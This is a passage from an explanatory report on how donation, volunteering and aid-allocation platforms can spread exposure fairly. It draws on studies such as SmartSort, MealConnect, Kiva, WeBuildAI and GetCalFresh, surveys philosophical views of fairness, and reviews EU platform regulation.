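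VolunteerMatch made SmartSort its default ranking. If the effect were the same across the country, about 30,000 connections a year would go to openings that would otherwise have had none. VolunteerMatch has since merged with Idealist, a nonprofit that lists jobs and volunteering, which finished combining the two platforms into one in September 2025. Idealist's announcement does not mention SmartSort (Idealist, 2025).

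Keyword searches on the combined site list the closest matches to the user's criteria first by default, according to Idealist. Organisations can also renew a listing to return it to the top of the results, and those with a paid membership can do so every seven days (Idealist, *Do you have any tips for how I can improve my volunteer listing?*). Renewal probably favours organisations with some money and someone who remembers to renew listings.

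### Volunteers who arrive through outside links

Some volunteers never see a site's ranking because they follow a link from an organisation's Facebook page or newsletter straight to its opening. Manshadi, Rodilitz and colleagues (2022), in *Online Algorithms for Matching Platforms with Multi-Channel Traffic*, found that such links brought in 30% of sign-ups by VolunteerMatch users in New York between August 2020 and March 2021. Some organisations received many volunteers this way and others almost none.

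A site could therefore send more of its own visitors to organisations that bring no traffic themselves. The researchers looked at 100 openings for remote volunteers that had each asked for five people. They found that, in hindsight, 49% of the sign-ups from the site's own visitors could have gone to openings that were still short of volunteers.

Doing this in real time is hard because the site doesn't know which organisations will attract outside volunteers later. Manshadi and colleagues propose a rule, Adaptive Capacity, that subtracts outside sign-ups from the number of places to fill. Suppose a charity needs five volunteers and has found three through its Facebook page. A standard penalty rule treats it as 60% full and moves it down the list. Adaptive Capacity treats it as needing two volunteers and having found none, so it applies no penalty yet. If outside volunteers fill all five places,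 the site stops recommending the charity.

Adaptive Capacity thus penalises a partly filled charity with outside traffic less than the standard rule does. To favour charities without such traffic from the start, the site would need to forecast it. For example, if the site expected the Facebook page to bring in four volunteers, it could plan to supply only one. Manshadi and colleagues describe a version of their rule for sites that know each opening's outside traffic in advance.

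Without any outside traffic, Adaptive Capacity has the same worst-case guarantee as the best existing rule, about 63% of what a site with perfect foresight could achieve. The guarantee improves as outside volunteers fill more of the places, because the site then makes fewer decisions that could be wrong. In simulations based on VolunteerMatch data, the rule produced fewer surplus sign-ups than an approximation of the site's ranking at the time. The researchers did not test it on live users. The rule requires organisations to state how many volunteers they need, and the site to record where each sign-up came from.

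### Offers that expire before a small agency can answer

Ranking an organisation higher on a list does not help it if it cannot reply in time. MealConnect, Feeding America's platform for donated food, has a tool called Real-Time for unexpected donations, such as a shop's unsold stock. Real-Time gave each food bank a list of local agencies, ranked on factors such as distance and responsiveness. The first agency had 90 minutes to accept. If it did not, the offer went to the next, and after four refusals the system stopped offering the donation. Stanford University reports that nearly a quarter of these donations went to waste.

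Putting responsive agencies first leaves small agencies with offers that others have refused, though it seems sensible when food is about to spoil. Saban and her colleagues proposed making offers to several agencies at once and giving them 45 minutes to reply. If more than one accepts, a ranking decides who gets the food. Their method accounts for each agency's need, estimated from the area it serves, and penalises further allocations to agencies that have already received a lot relative to that need. This leaves the food bank better prepared for later donations.

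Offering a donation to agencies simultaneously can help. In a hypothetical case, a large agency accepts 80% of offers within 90 minutes and a small one accepts 30%, and they respond independently.

| Rule | Large agency gets the food | Small agency gets the food | Neither | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large agency first, then small | 80% | 6% | 14% | 3 hours |
| Small agency first, then large | 56% | 30% | 14% | 3 hours |
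| Both at once, with priority for the small agency | 56% | 30% | 14% | 90 minutes |

Giving the small agency the first offer is fairer, but 70% of the time the food must wait for a second offer. Simultaneous offers achieve the same split in half the time, which leaves time to try other agencies, so less food is wasted. However, 24% of the time the large agency accepts and then loses the food to the small one. If this happens often, its staff may stop replying.

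A shorter deadline alone might not help small agencies. If they miss a 90-minute window because nobody is free to check the system, they will miss a 45-minute window more often. The proposal can still help them because they also receive more offers and can win ties.

Feeding America adopted only some of the proposals. According to its *MealConnect FY25 Impact Report* (2025), the main change was to adjust how long agencies have to respond so that the system could make more offers. The report gives no figures for the effect on small agencies or on waste. The summary at the top of Stanford's article credits the updated system with sending more food to smaller food banks, but the improvements described in the article itself come from simulations. Those simulations used real donation data and found less waste and more equity than under the existing rule. They are good evidence that the full design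 could work, but they don't measure the effects of the partial version that Feeding America adopted.

### Helping recipients present themselves

Some recipients get fewer responses because of how they present themselves, which a ranking rule does not change. *Smiles in Profiles* (Athey, Karlan and colleagues, 2026) studies this on Kiva, where lenders choose borrowers from profiles with photos. It distinguishes a borrower's *type*, such as age or gender, from the much more easily changed *style* of the photo, such as whether the borrower is smiling.

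Profiles of men raised about $30 a day less than profiles of women, a gap of roughly 25%. Lenders also favoured smiling borrowers, and 77% of the women smiled in their photos compared with 33% of the men. To separate the effects, the researchers ran two online experiments with 846 people who had recently given to charity. They used AI to produce versions of the same photo that differed in only one feature, then asked participants to choose between borrowers. Participants were considerably more likely to choose a borrower who was smiling and less likely to choose one wearing sunglasses. They chose men about 32% less often than women when the profiles were otherwise identical, so smiling explains only part of the gap.

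The researchers then built a model of lenders' choices and used it to compare two policies. In one, Kiva advises borrowers to smile and to avoid photos in which their body fills most of the frame. In the other, it leaves the photos as they are and displays profiles in the preferred style more prominently. Both policies raised the number of loans, but advising borrowers made funding more equal, while promoting certain profiles made it less equal. Athey and colleagues point out that a recommender trained on funding data would also favour profiles in the preferred style.

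To see why the policies differ, suppose that a smile adds 10 percentage points to a borrower's chance of getting a loan. With the existing photos, smiling adds 7.7 points to the average for women and 3.3 points for men. If everyone smiles, smiling adds 10 points for both groups, and this part of the gap disappears. If the site instead promotes borrowers who already smile, it gives more exposure to women, who are already ahead.

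However, a smile may help a borrower mainly by drawing lenders away from other borrowers. If the number of lenders is fixed and everybody smiles, borrowers as a group are no better off. In the researchers' model, lenders first decide whether to lend at all, so more attractive profiles can bring in extra money. It is uncertain whether this would happen on Kiva, because the participants were not Kiva's own lenders and most of the borrowers they saw were artificial. Also, not every borrower would follow advice to smile.

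The study found no sign that style helps predict repayment. Recommending smiling borrowers therefore doesn't direct money to safer loans, and unsmiling borrowers lose out for a reason unrelated to loan quality. A charity with a dull photo or a thin page could be in the same position.

Athey and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Kiva added a row of underfunded loans to its pages. Anonymous visitors put more than twice as many loans from this row into their baskets as from a comparison row, and the new row had no measurable effect on the others. This suggests that some visitors were willing to support underfunded borrowers once they could see them, although they may not have gone on to fund the loans in their baskets. ideas42, an organisation that applies behavioural science to social problems, reached a similar conclusion from a pilot of pop-up messages recommending smaller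 local nonprofits. It found that donors are interested in such organisations but need to see them at the right moment.

### Personalised advice that avoids crowding

Sending users to less popular recipients can overload those recipients if the site sends everyone to the same ones. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in New York City, where 13- and 14-year-olds rank their high school choices from over 900 programmes. Many Black, Hispanic and low-income students could have got into stronger programmes at least as close to home but never applied. The city already tells applicants their chance of admission to each programme, and calls it "high" if it is at least 99%.

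Sending every student a list of good nearby programmes where they have a high chance of admission can lower that chance, because it holds only if other students apply as they did before. Suppose a programme has 30 spare places and the city recommends it to 300 students. If 20% of them follow the advice, 60 students apply and half are rejected, although the city told all of them they were almost certain to get in. In simulations with the city's data, acceptance rates fell steeply when every eligible student received every suitable recommendation. Students with few good programmes nearby suffered most, because the same few programmes appeared on all their lists.

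Chiang and colleagues dealt with this by limiting how many students received each recommendation. They first simulated past admissions to find how many recommendations each programme could receive while still accepting at least 80% of the students who followed them. They then divided the permitted recommendations among students, aiming for as many good matches as possible. In the example above, the limit would be about 187 students, of whom 37 would apply for the 30 places. If 40% followed the advice instead of 20%, the limit would have to be halved, so the method depends on a reasonable guess about take-up.

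A randomised trial in the 2025–26 admissions round tested the recommendations with students from middle schools that had sent few applicants to strong programmes.

| Outcome | 444 students with recommendations | 822 students without |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to a programme on their list | 16.4% | 10.5% |
| Got a place at one | 5.6% | 3.3% |

For the students without recommendations, "their list" means the programmes the city would have recommended to them. The rise in applications is statistically significant (p = 0.011), but the rise in places is less certain (p = 0.071) because it rests on only about 25 students in each group. No student with recommendations was rejected by a programme on their list. Those who applied but did not get a place there had all got into a programme they ranked higher.

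The trial is good evidence that personal recommendations change where students apply, but its 444 students were too few to crowd the city's high schools. The case for the limits therefore rests mainly on the simulations, in which the limits kept acceptance rates high without making the recommendations less effective overall. Chiang and colleagues also cite a trial of online job-search advice in which the benefits to each person shrank as more people received it, which suggests that crowding is a real problem.

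On a volunteering site, the same capacity limits would stop the recommender from sending hundreds of people to an organisation with ten places. As a side effect, they would spread recommendations more widely, but only if places were scarce. An organisation that can take any number of donations would never reach a limit, so the limits would do little for small charities competing with it for donors.

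### Separate budgets for separate groups

An organisation that cannot change a platform's algorithm can still choose how to divide its own spending. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, worked with a US state agency that used Google ads to tell people about grants and advice for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, so equity here concerns the users who see the ads. Between April and November 2024, however, 55% of the views from people whose gender Google had inferred came from men. These views came from a campaign that aimed to get as many clicks as possible, and men clicked more often.

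A direct solution is to run one campaign for men and another for women, each with half the budget. But Google does not assign a gender to everyone, and it lets advertisers reach people in its "unknown" category only together with men or women. Two single-gender campaigns would leave these people out. They are more likely to have a small online footprint, which is associated with low income, so trying to be fair to women could exclude another disadvantaged group.

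Corpus and Koenecke therefore alternated between two pairs of campaigns for six weeks in early 2025. In the first pair, one campaign targeted women and the other targeted men and users of unknown gender. In the second, one campaign targeted men and the other targeted women and users of unknown gender.

| Campaign to maximise clicks | Men's share of spending | Men's share of views |
|---|---|---|
| Original, aimed at everyone | 56.3% | 55.0% |
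| One gender plus unknown users | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| One gender only | 49.9% | 52.2% |

Single-gender campaigns balanced spending almost exactly and removed more than half of the imbalance in views. Including users of unknown gender preserved their access to the ads but barely changed men's share of views, which fell from 55.0% to 54.7%, well within the margin of error. In another campaign, which aimed to get people to use the agency's website, women started with slightly more of the views. Single-gender targeting overshot, raising men's share from 48.6% to 52.6%.

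Equal spending doesn't produce equal exposure when one group costs more to reach, as women did in the single-gender campaigns. Suppose 1,000 views cost $25 from women and $20 from men. Spending $100 on each group would buy 4,000 views from women and 5,000 from men. To equalise views with the same $200, the advertiser would have to spend about $111 on women and $89 on men, which would buy about 8,890 views in total instead of 9,000.

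Narrow targeting also raised the overall cost per view, which was lowest when the agency targeted everyone, higher in the mixed campaigns, and highest when it targeted one gender at a time. Some of the changes may have had other causes, since the original campaigns ran from spring to autumn and the new ones in winter. The agency would also need to keep adjusting its budgets as prices changed.

After a lawsuit by the US housing department, Meta began automatically adjusting who sees housing, job and credit ads on its platforms so that the audience resembles the eligible users in age, gender and race. Corpus and Koenecke cite earlier research which found that separate budgets gave advertisers more control at a lower cost than Meta's system. A state agency might also want to reach groups that Meta's system does not adjust for, such as Spanish speakers.

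A donation site could set aside some of its recommendations for a group of recipients, such as rural charities, but one charity in the group could still receive all of them.

### Matching the rule to the cause

The rules need different information and address different causes of exclusion, so a site should find out why an organisation goes unserved before choosing a rule.

| Rule | What the site needs to know | Cause of exclusion it treats | Evidence so far |
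|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty after each sign-up | Recent sign-ups and a rough measure of appeal | Others always rank slightly higher | Live tests in two regions |
| Adaptive Capacity | Places needed, chance of each sign-up and source of each volunteer | The site's visitors go to organisations that are already full | Simulation |
| Simultaneous offers | Need and response rates | Slow replies | Simulation; shorter deadline adopted |
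| Advice on presentation | Which features attract users | Unappealing profiles | Online experiments and simulation |
| Limits on recommendations | Places available and likely take-up | Too many users go to the same place | Small randomised trial and simulation |
| Separate budgets | Group labels and the cost of reaching each group | Cheaper or more responsive groups absorb the budget | Six-week live campaign |

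The legal advice clinic, which had no record, would do well under SmartSort because a new opening gets a high score for being recent and has no sign-ups to count against it. Exploration would also help, but SmartSort gives the clinic exposure without requiring the site to estimate its response rate. A penalty would also give more exposure to the museum, which users like less than the alternatives, but the site would probably lose some sign-ups, so advice on presentation would be worth trying first.

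A penalty would work particularly well for the food bank that came second for every user. Each sign-up for the cat rescue or the youth theatre would lower that organisation's score, and the food bank is so close behind that it would soon rank first.

A rule can fail when it treats the wrong cause, as it could with the animal shelter, where half of the sign-ups lapse. A penalty based on sign-ups would move the shelter down the list because of sign-ups from volunteers it never got, so the site should count confirmed places instead. But a shelter with few confirmed places would then stay near the top and collect more sign-ups that nobody answers.

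## How much efficiency to give up, and who should decide

Choosing α is a value judgment, so a site cannot determine the right α from data on response rates. GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for food aid, faced this choice in its advertising, and researchers asked the public what it should do.

### Three English speakers for one Spanish speaker

The nonprofit Code for America runs GetCalFresh and budgets about $400 a day for Google search ads in San Diego. Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues report in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* that, under Google's default settings, about 7% of the applicants who came through these ads were Spanish speakers. In San Diego, 23% of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish at home. Here, the user who sees the ad is also the recipient who benefits from it.

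Spanish speakers were missing mainly because each Spanish-speaking applicant cost more to recruit. To measure the difference, the researchers ran an English campaign and a Spanish campaign for two weeks in autumn 2020, alternating them in four-hour blocks so that they would not bid against each other. The table shows how many applicants a day the full budget would bring. Its middle rows are based on the researchers' assumption that results change in proportion to spending.

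| Budget spent on Spanish ads | English-speaking applicants | Spanish-speaking applicants | Total | Spanish speakers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 3 | 39 | 8% |
| 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 | 14% |
| 42% | 24 | 7 | 31 | 23% |
| All | 7 | 13 | 20 | 65% |

Matching the 23% benchmark would therefore lower the total by about eight applicants a day, a price of fairness of 20%.

Moving the whole budget to Spanish ads loses 29 English speakers and gains 10 Spanish speakers, so about three English speakers are lost for each Spanish speaker gained. Koenecke and colleagues describe this as a trade of one for six, which doesn't match their own counts. They also report that applicants from the Spanish campaign cost 3.8 times as much on average, but getting 20 applicants instead of 39 for the same money implies a ratio of about two. A different way of averaging daily costs might explain some of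 the gap, but they don't reconcile the figures. The daily counts matter most because the researchers used them to build their survey options.

The price also depended on a software setting. For the next two weeks, the researchers set Google's ad system to aim for a fixed cost per applicant instead of as many applicants as possible, and Spanish-speaking applicants then cost only 1.4 times as much as English-speaking ones. An advertiser should try such settings before asking anyone how much efficiency to give up.

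### What people chose

The researchers recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans through an online panel, of whom 1,532 passed checks on attention and understanding. Respondents learned that Spanish speakers make up 23% of poor people in San Diego. They then chose between two budgets at a time, each described by the number of English- and Spanish-speaking applicants it would bring. The six budgets made 15 pairs, and the researchers treated the budget a person chose most often as that person's favourite.

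Only 626 respondents saw trade-offs based on the real ads. The others saw invented ones in which Spanish speakers cost no more than English speakers. The results below are for the costlier of the two real trade-offs, adjusted to match the US population.

| Preferred the highest total | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| As their favourite of the six budgets | 27% | 48% |
| In a straight choice against the budget closest to 23% Spanish speakers | 37% | 58% |

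Most people in both parties thus favoured a budget that gave up some efficiency, but most Republicans would not give up enough to reach 23%. The straight choice is better evidence than the choice among six budgets, because five of the six gave up some applicants, so a person who answered carelessly would usually count as a supporter of equity.

Some of the support for the highest total may have come from a preference for English speakers. When the researchers reversed the costs, so that recruiting English speakers lowered the total, Republicans were still the group most likely to choose recruiting as many English speakers as possible, though most Republicans did not.

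Respondents gave the opposite answer to another question. Asked to choose between recruiting one Spanish-speaking applicant and six English-speaking ones, most people in both parties chose the six. This trade was about twice as steep as the one in the budgets. However, other respondents chose between one and three, which is close to the real rate, and most of them also chose the English speakers.

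The two answers are compatible if the value of recruiting another Spanish speaker depends on how many have already applied. Each Spanish speaker gained means about three English speakers lost. Someone who always values a Spanish-speaking applicant twice as much as an English-speaking one should therefore want the entire budget spent on English ads, while someone who always values the Spanish-speaking applicant four times as much should want it all spent on Spanish ads. Many respondents chose a split in between, so they probably cared about the proportion of applicants from each group, which the question about one person against six leaves out. The budget question is a better guide for GetCalFresh because it describes the decision the service has to make. The shorter question still shows that every step towards 23% leaves some English speakers without help.

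The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses in the survey. They did not translate it into Spanish or seek out people who receive food aid, although respondents who had received food aid answered much like the others. Respondents may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, or sided with the smaller group as the underdog.

After the study, GetCalFresh changed its Google budgets to recruit more Spanish speakers, roughly in line with their share of the poor population.

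### Whether an organisation can have a claim

The people in the GetCalFresh table may be short of food. Organisation J in the running example is not a person, so it is less obvious that a site wrongs anyone by never recommending it.

The distinction hardly matters for the job applicants in Singh and Joachims' example or the borrowers on Kiva, who lose money themselves when nobody sees them, as does a musician or a shopkeeper. A food pantry is different because it exists for its clients. If J closed and its clients got the same meals from A, it would be hard to say who had lost out, apart from J's staff. But if J were the only pantry in its district, its clients would lose their meals, so the complaint about its lack of exposure would really be theirs.

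An organisation might still have a claim against a particular site because of how that site has treated it. Suppose a volunteering site invites charities to join, charges some of them a membership fee and tells them it will help them find volunteers. A charity that fills in its profile and then never appears in anyone's recommendations has a reasonable complaint. But the site could answer that complaint by giving the charity modest exposure or by telling it honestly what to expect, so the claim is much weaker than a right to an equal share of exposure.

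A site may also have practical reasons to keep many organisations going. Donors get more choice, and some organisations may be trying approaches that turn out to work well. These reasons concern what the organisations do for others, so they don't justify treating every organisation alike either.

### Highest total, priority, enough, or a fair chance

If the people served are what matters, the site needs to decide how to weigh their interests. Suppose it can direct 20 donations a week to either a town pantry or a village pantry, each with 100 clients. Without the donations, each town client has five proper dinners a week and each village client has three. A donation pays for ten dinners in town but six in the village, where deliveries cost more.

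| View | Donations to town and village | Dinners per client, town | Dinners per client, village | Extra dinners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 20 and 0 | 7 | 3 | 200 |
| Priority for the worse off (α = 1) | 10 and 10 | 6 | 3.6 | 160 |
| Four dinners for everyone first | 3 and 17 | 5.3 | 4 | 132 |
| Coin toss for all 20 | 20 and 0, or 0 and 20 | 7 or 5 | 3 or 4.2 | 200 or 120 |

*Maximising the total* is appealing because it counts every dinner equally, whoever eats it. But if extra dinners help hungrier people more, counting benefit instead of dinners can already move some donations towards the village.

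The *priority view*, which Derek Parfit described in his lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991), goes further by holding that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. On this view, the village would deserve extra weight even if a dinner did the same amount of good in both places. Equality measures can improve when someone loses and nobody gains. The priority view avoids this problem because every benefit counts for something, but it is difficult to decide how much extra weight to give. At α = 1 the donations divide evenly, and at higher values more of them go to the village.

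Others care most that everyone has *enough*. Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that inequality is not objectionable in itself if everyone has enough. The idea is easy to explain to a board, and many people find it natural for food or medical care. But it can require giving up the most efficiency of any option, as it does here, and the result depends heavily on how much counts as enough. If three dinners were enough, the site could send every donation to the town.

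A guaranteed minimum of 50 recommendations per organisation looks similar, but it only ensures that each organisation is seen. Its clients may still not have enough of what they need.

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek made the case for *a fair chance by lottery*. He imagined a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He would toss a coin, which gives all six the same chance of survival. He argued that each person stands to lose only their own life, and that nobody suffers the sum of five deaths. Most philosophers who have replied think the five should be saved, and it is hard to believe that a coin toss would be right with a million people on one side.

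John Broome's *Fairness* (1990) makes a more moderate case. Broome held that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When a good cannot be divided and the claims are equal, a lottery at least gives each person a chance of getting it. He accepted that fairness can be outweighed, so a large enough difference in total benefit could justify skipping the lottery.

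A lottery has little advantage when recommendations can be divided, as they usually can. Tossing a coin to decide which pantry gets all 20 donations produces 160 extra dinners on average, the same as splitting them evenly, but leaves one pantry with nothing. Lotteries are more useful when help has no effect below a minimum amount. Of the ten soup kitchens discussed earlier, which each need six volunteers to open, only two or three open in an average week under an equal split. If the site instead drew the kitchens in random order each week and filled each one before moving to the next, about 6.3 would open on average. Always starting with A and working down would open about 6.8, but J would almost never open, whereas under the lottery it would open in about six weeks out of ten. That seems worth having half a kitchen fewer open each week on average.

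### The charity that splits in two

Sharing recommendations equally among organisations is seriously flawed because each charity's share depends on how many organisations are registered, regardless of need or results. Suppose J registers as two separate charities with the same staff and clients. An equal split among 11 organisations gives each of them about 91 of the 1,000 recommendations, so J's two halves get 182 instead of 100. The other nine organisations lose nine recommendations each, and any meals that some people gain are lost by others. Conversely, two charities that merged to save on rent would lose almost half of their combined recommendations.

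If a site counts sign-ups for each opening rather than for each organisation, an organisation could avoid most of the penalty without setting up a new charity. SmartSort, which raised coverage on VolunteerMatch, counts sign-ups this way, so an organisation that needs ten volunteers could post ten openings for one volunteer each.

A site can limit gaming by treating branches with the same management as one organisation. The more serious objection is that, even without gaming, a pantry with 40 clients would get as many recommendations as one with 400, or ten times as many per client.

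Weighting by need handles this problem well. If each organisation's recommendations are proportional to the number of people in need it serves, each half of J gets half of J's share, so splitting gains nothing. *Automating Food Drop* (2024) applies this standard to food donations in California by comparing the food each county receives with its food-insecure population. The rule it proposes came close to proportional shares across the state. A greedy alternative was about as efficient for truck drivers but less fair.

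But need is a poor measure of what an organisation achieves. If the village pantry were so badly run that a donation paid for only one dinner, it would still receive half of the 20 donations, because its clients would be just as hungry. Those 10 donations would buy 10 dinners instead of the 100 they could have bought in town. Need figures can also be missing, as Food Rescue Hero found with food insecurity, and organisations that report their own client numbers have a reason to exaggerate.

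Another reply is to screen for quality first and then spread recommendations among the organisations that pass. A basic check could remove fraudulent and inactive charities, but it would leave the badly run pantry on the list. A stricter check could remove the pantry too, but it might also exclude the legal advice clinic, which may do excellent work but has no evidence of it. The site could gather the evidence itself. If that took two hours for each of 5,000 small charities, the site would need more than five full-time staff for a year. The charities that passed could still differ greatly in effectiveness.

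These replies weaken the objection without removing it. Someone who knows that one charity does ten times as much good per dollar as another has a strong reason to recommend the first, and giving the second equal exposure would be hard to defend to the people who go without help as a result. But the objection applies equally to maximising engagement. A's response rate of 5.0% shows that A appeals to users, which might be due more to its photos than to its results. A site with good evidence on effectiveness should include it in the value of a response. Without such evidence, a site has no reason to assume that its top-ranked organisations do the most good, so giving some recommendations to lower-ranked ones may sacrifice nothing important.

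### How a food charity's partners built its allocation rule

Reasonable people disagree about these views, so it matters who chooses. GetCalFresh consulted the general public. 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers take surplus food from shops to other nonprofits, tried letting the people involved design the rule.

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes the year-long project. The charity's dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation by hand, and on a busy day each handled more than 100. They often chose for convenience and tended to remember the organisations they had used recently. As a result, 20% of recipient organisations had received 70% of the donations, though nobody had planned this.

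In this project, efficiency meant a short distance between donor and recipient, and equity meant giving more to recipients in greater need. The two can conflict because donors are often in wealthier areas, so the nearest recipient may not be the neediest.

The 23 participants came from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and food donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty, number of clients and weeks since their last donation. The researchers drew these factors from earlier work with the charity's partners, including *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo). A computer model then learned how much weight each participant gave to each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15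 who completed every stage, 10 chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings with the *Borda rule*, which gives points for each position. With ten possible recipients, for example, first place earns nine points, second place eight and last place none. The dispatcher sees the 12 recipients with the most points and makes the final choice.

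Almost all participants thought some groups should have more say than others. On average, they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Only three employees and eight people from recipient organisations took part, so each employee's model counted about five times as much as each recipient's.

The researchers tested the rule on 1,760 past donations.

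| | Dispatchers | Participants' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of donations | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Share of donations to the less-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

By these figures, the rule was both fairer and slightly more efficient, which suggests that the dispatchers' choices were well below the frontier. However, the comparison probably overstates the rule's advantage. The simulation checked whether each recipient was open and accepted that type of food, but left out the unanswered calls and refusals that dispatchers had to deal with.

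The Borda rule can also reward an organisation for splitting. Suppose three of five models rank pantry X above pantry Y and the other two rank Y above X, so X wins by three points to two. Y then splits into Y1 and Y2, which every model ranks next to each other with Y1 ahead. X now gets two points from each of the three models that rank it first, or six in total. Y1 gets one point from each of those three models and two from each of the others, or seven in total, so Y1 wins even though no model has changed its ranking of X relative to Y. A site that used this method would have to treat such pairs as one candidate.

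### Who was missing from the room

All but one of the participants were white, and the other was Asian. The researchers attributed this to relying on volunteers in a city where most nonprofit staff and volunteers are white, and planned to recruit more widely. They did not include the people who eat the food. These clients usually don't know how the food reached them, and 412 Food Rescue did not have their contact details for privacy reasons. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

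Participants also had to give several hours over a year, and eight dropped out of later sessions because their schedules or jobs changed. An organisation with only one organiser, like the animal shelter, would have struggled to join. The organisations a platform serves worst may therefore be the least likely to help design its rules.

Participation can still change people's views. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but some volunteers gave the recipients' needs equal weight. *WeBuildAI* reports that participants generally came to trust the charity more, but one volunteer trusted it less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered to her.

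How the researchers asked also affected the answers, as it did in the GetCalFresh survey. One employee's written rules favoured recipients in poor areas, but when she compared pairs of recipients, she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She kept the version based on her comparisons because she considered it more realistic. Asking people in more than one way and showing them where their answers conflict, as this project did, seems the best way to avoid mistaking the effect of a question for a settled view.

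Consultation achieves less when the organiser does not have to use it. Since 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) notes that the county's documents record six community meetings about the project. But no official document shows that the county considered or rejected the findings of a 2019 study with affected families. In the food project, by contrast, each participant's model had a vote on every simulated donation.

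412 Food Rescue later adopted a simpler tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which Food Rescue Hero developed with researchers including Lee. It removes recipients that are closed or cannot take the food, then favours those that are nearby or have not had a donation for a while. It leaves out the measures of local need that participants had wanted. 412 Food Rescue's lead dispatcher says the tool helps staff spread donations to newer and underserved nonprofits, but Food Rescue Hero gives no figures for the change.

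### What the law lets an organisation find out

Most organisations will never have a say in how a platform ranks them, but in the European Union some have a legal right to know roughly how the ranking works. The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019, which was still in force in late 2026, covers sites that connect businesses with consumers. A site must state in its terms the main factors that determine its ranking and why they matter more than others. If a business can pay to rank higher, the site must explain how. Search engines must publish a similar description, but neither they nor the sites have to reveal their algorithms.

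The regulation protects businesses established in the EU that offer goods or services to consumers there. A charity shop that sells clothes through an online marketplace fits this description. A charity that only asks for donations or volunteers may not, because it isn't clearly offering consumers anything.

Such a charity may get more from the Digital Services Act, another EU law. It requires online platforms to explain in plain language the main criteria their recommenders use and how important each one is, even if nothing is being sold. But it exempts small companies, which probably include many donation and volunteering sites.

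Some of these rules may not apply to AI assistants. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that the EU's definition of a search engine relies on references to other websites, so an assistant that names three charities without linking to a source might not count as one. Göhsl is discussing the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, but that law takes its definition from the 2019 regulation, so the regulation's rule on ranking may not cover such an assistant either.

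The 2019 regulation may soon be repealed. The European Commission proposed this in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify digital law, arguing that newer laws had made much of the regulation redundant. EU leaders wanted agreement on the package by the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679* (2026). National governments settled their negotiating position only on 21 October. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

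Even where these laws apply, they give an organisation a general description of the ranking but no right to exposure. J could learn that predicted response is the main factor, but the ranking rules do not entitle it to learn that its own predicted response is 3.2%, or that the site recommended it to nobody last week. To get these figures, J would have to ask for its row in the auditor's table, and the site could refuse.
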